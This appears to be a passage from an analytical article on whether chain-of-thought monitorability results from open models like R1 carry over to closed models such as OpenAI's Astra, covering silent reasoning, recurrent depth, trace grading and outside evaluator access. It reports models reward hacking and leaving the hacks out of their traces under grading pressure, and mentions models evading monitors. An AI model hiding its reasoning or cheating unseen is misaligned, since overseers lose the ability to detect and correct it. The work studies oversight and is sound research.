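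According to one argument, a model has to write down any work that it can't fit into the computation for one token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) ties that limit to the number of transformer blocks, since information moves only forward through them.

A model that runs its blocks more than once can do more reasoning before it has to write anything down. In Xin's task, a model follows letters as they swap boxes. If each swap used up ten blocks, a model with 30 blocks could follow three swaps without writing anything down, or six if it ran the blocks twice. On a problem with five swaps, the model would need its trace if it ran the blocks once but not if it ran them twice, even if the two traces were identical.

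Experiments that cut or resample R1's traces show where R1, which runs its layers once per token, needed its written steps. A model that loops through its layers might not need the same steps. This difference affects the comparison less for hints that require no written work, because R1 can already use those without writing out any reasoning.

Whether Astra has recurrent depth is less certain than many accounts suggest. The claim comes from a report by the news site The Information about two days before the release. The discussion of monitorability in OpenAI's system card mentions architectural changes only in general terms. Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report, although Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes as fact a change that lets models think longer before each token.

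Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the report in a statement that Raschka reproduces. He put the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This fits a model that runs its blocks twice, but as Raschka points out, it also fits a model with twice as many ordinary blocks. Pachocki agreed that trace monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes", as Fortune (2026) also reported. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki co-authored the paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report losses of monitorability.

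Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops but doubts that they obscure its reasoning. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, but few people think Sol's shorter output makes it much harder to interpret.

Avoiding mistakes is a good explanation for shorter traces, but a model would also write less if it did more of its work silently. The institute's test without a trace separates these possibilities, and it suggests that Astra can do much more silently. Loops may have contributed to this ability, or better training alone may have produced it. Either way, the fourth premise is doubtful when R1 is the comparison.

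Open models could help separate the two explanations. ByteDance's 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro-Thinking runs 48 blocks four times. Another research model, with 3.5 billion parameters, lets the user choose the number of loops, such as 8, 32 or 64. Researchers could cut or corrupt that model's traces at each setting and see whether its answers depend less on the text as the loops increase. The weights would stay the same, so a difference couldn't come from training. The model can write a chain of thought, but it is far smaller than R1 and might not use one well.

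A related experiment suggests that the result may depend on later training. Raschka describes a model with about 1 billion parameters that passes its final internal state from each token to the next. It wrote shorter traces on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after researchers trained it to follow instructions. The study didn't test whether the shorter traces were less faithful.

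### What makes a trace less monitorable

On 10 November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of how monitorability changes across a model's development. They used two proxies: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and controllability.

| Factor | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (lower perplexity) | Better reasoning without a trace |
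| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and that models with more control over their traces were not always better at evading monitors.

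Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any training in reasoning. Developers usually give its logarithm:

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 is about 0.91, and that a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics was at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

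The fourth premise errs in a predictable direction because perplexity is linked to silent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), gathers evidence that models with better base predictions can do more reasoning without writing it out. Open models show a similar trend with size. Xin found that the larger Qwen3 models could track more swaps without writing them down. So if R1 needs its written steps for some task, a much stronger closed model may need them less, and R1's results would then overstate how much the closed model depends on its trace.

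OpenAI had earlier said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes were not the particular cause of Astra's increased controllability. The November study's findings do not contradict this, because they show architecture affecting the other proxy, reasoning without a trace. But the card also reports that the two proxies rose together, so their causes may not be entirely separate.

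The effect of reinforcement learning on an open model's controllability did not carry over to a closed one. Reinforcement learning lowered the controllability of the open OLMo model in OpenAI's March 2026 study, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OLMo's training covered only mathematics, and Astra's was surely much broader, but nobody has shown that this explains the opposite results.

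The models may also differ in their pretraining data. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI's explanation leaves out this data, which may now contain many examples of laboratories monitoring chains of thought. A model could learn from these examples that developers read its chain of thought. R1 came out in January 2025, before researchers had written most of this material, so it would have had much less chance to learn this.

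### When training grades the trace

The third premise concerns pressure on the text of the trace. DeepSeek scored R1's traces for language and, briefly, for harmlessness. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's traces. If both accounts are right, R1 was under more direct pressure than Astra, and this difference could explain some of R1's omissions. But Astra's monitorability still fell, so the absence of direct grading doesn't guarantee an informative trace.

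A developer may also grade traces by accident. Reinforcement learning runs use many programs and models to score attempts. If one of them receives the trace along with the answer, it can reward or penalize the trace's content, even when the developer meant to score only the answer. A model that exploits a flaw in a test and writes this in its trace would then lose reward for writing it.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon shows how large the effect of such pressure can be. In passages that Cheng quotes, the report describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the traces. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

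Google compared this with a similar run in which the thoughts were hidden from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The grading is therefore a likely cause, since reinforcement learning alone did not have the same effect. But this was one small run, and it measured admissions of cheating, which there is an obvious reason to penalize. A grader might not penalize a mention of a professor's opinion in the same way.

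Training can also make traces more monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's own output. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to write traces that satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models they applied it to. Earlier training had made these models' traces less monitorable, for instance by compressing them or by teaching the model to evade a monitor.

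Two models with the same architecture and similar ability could have very different traces because of one stage of training. To apply a result from an open model to a closed one, outsiders would need to know whether any grader had access to the traces, what it rewarded, and for how long. DeepSeek published enough to answer most of these questions for R1, but for closed models outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them.

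### The case for transfer

These problems weaken the argument from open models less than they seem to, at least for some conclusions. Open and closed reasoning models are trained in broadly the same way, and Raschka expects Astra to be a model of this kind too, whatever its architecture. A reward for correct answers does not encourage any of these models to mention a hint.

For simple hints, a closed model's greater capability even supports the inference from an open one. METR found that models can use a professor's opinion or an answer key without writing anything, and a stronger model should be at least as able to do this. If R1 can follow such a hint without mentioning it in its trace, a more capable model very probably can too, though it won't necessarily do so as often.

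Some patterns have also appeared in matched tests. In Anthropic's comparison, both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge most of the hints they followed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) ran the same tests on OpenAI's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an R1 distillation and the open Kimi K2 Thinking. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI later found the same relation in Astra. Later evidence gives less support to the study's finding that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time caused no substantial harm to monitorability.

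Relations between variables thus seem to carry over between models better than the values of those variables do. Longer traces have revealed more, and necessary work has appeared in the trace, from the models of 2025 to Astra, even though the length of a typical trace and the amount of work that needs one have both changed. The reversal in controllability shows that relations can also fail to carry over, so it helps to have a reason to expect a particular one to hold. The argument about limited depth gives a reason to expect that necessary work will still appear in the trace.

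Another advantage of open results is that others can check them. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets from its monitorability tests, along with code for the score, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Researchers can run these tests on open models, change the monitor or the prompts, and see which results still hold. A developer can then run the improved test on its hidden traces. Reusing a method this way requires far weaker assumptions than applying a percentage measured on an open model to a closed one.

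### Giving outside evaluators the raw trace

An evaluator with access to a closed model's raw traces can plant hints in its questions and count the acknowledgments in the traces, without assuming that the model resembles R1. The evaluator still has to show that the test measures faithfulness.

Davies and Bearman want developers to give this access to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, together with relevant details of the architecture. This is the first of five indicators that they want developers to report:

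| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and design details for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test, before and after post-training |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviors that evade the monitoring system |
| Uplift | How much the trace improves on monitoring actions alone |

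They chose these indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each for how informative and practical it would be. In their audit, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported the full set, but every indicator had been reported by at least one developer. None reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Developers also use different tasks and measures, so readers can't easily compare their scores.

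Architectural details matter as much as the traces, because a trace can look complete even if it leaves out most of the model's work. An evaluator who knew whether Astra loops its blocks, and how many times, could judge how much work to expect outside the trace. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share such details when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks. Google says it may grant access to raw traces when proportionate to a specific purpose.

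Developers have sometimes let outside evaluators read their models' chains of thought. In a pilot assessment in February and March 2026, several developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Outside access to Astra was much shorter. Apollo tested it for three days and could see its traces on two of them. Apollo couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of evaluations with that of the older GPT-5.5.

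The AI Security Institute examined Astra's raw reasoning in single exchanges and could generally understand it, though it was more compressed than in earlier models and contained more phrases with unclear meanings. The institute ran out of time to test Astra as an agent. It also found that, when it used the same interface as customers, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it had planned to rely on for monitoring were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. Because of these limits, it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

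OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can sample from the model at different points in training. Apollo will place a team of six in the company for four months. Its work will include assessing whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion could be detected.

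Those assessments could test the second and third premises in a way that published papers can't. With checkpoints from a single run, an evaluator could measure how acknowledgment of hints changes during training and check whether any grader was given the trace. The agreements don't guarantee this experiment, and resampling or activation probes might need further permissions.

Apollo is also limited in what it can publish. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Readers may still have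 to take some of the evidence on trust, whereas anyone with enough hardware can download R1 and repeat the test.
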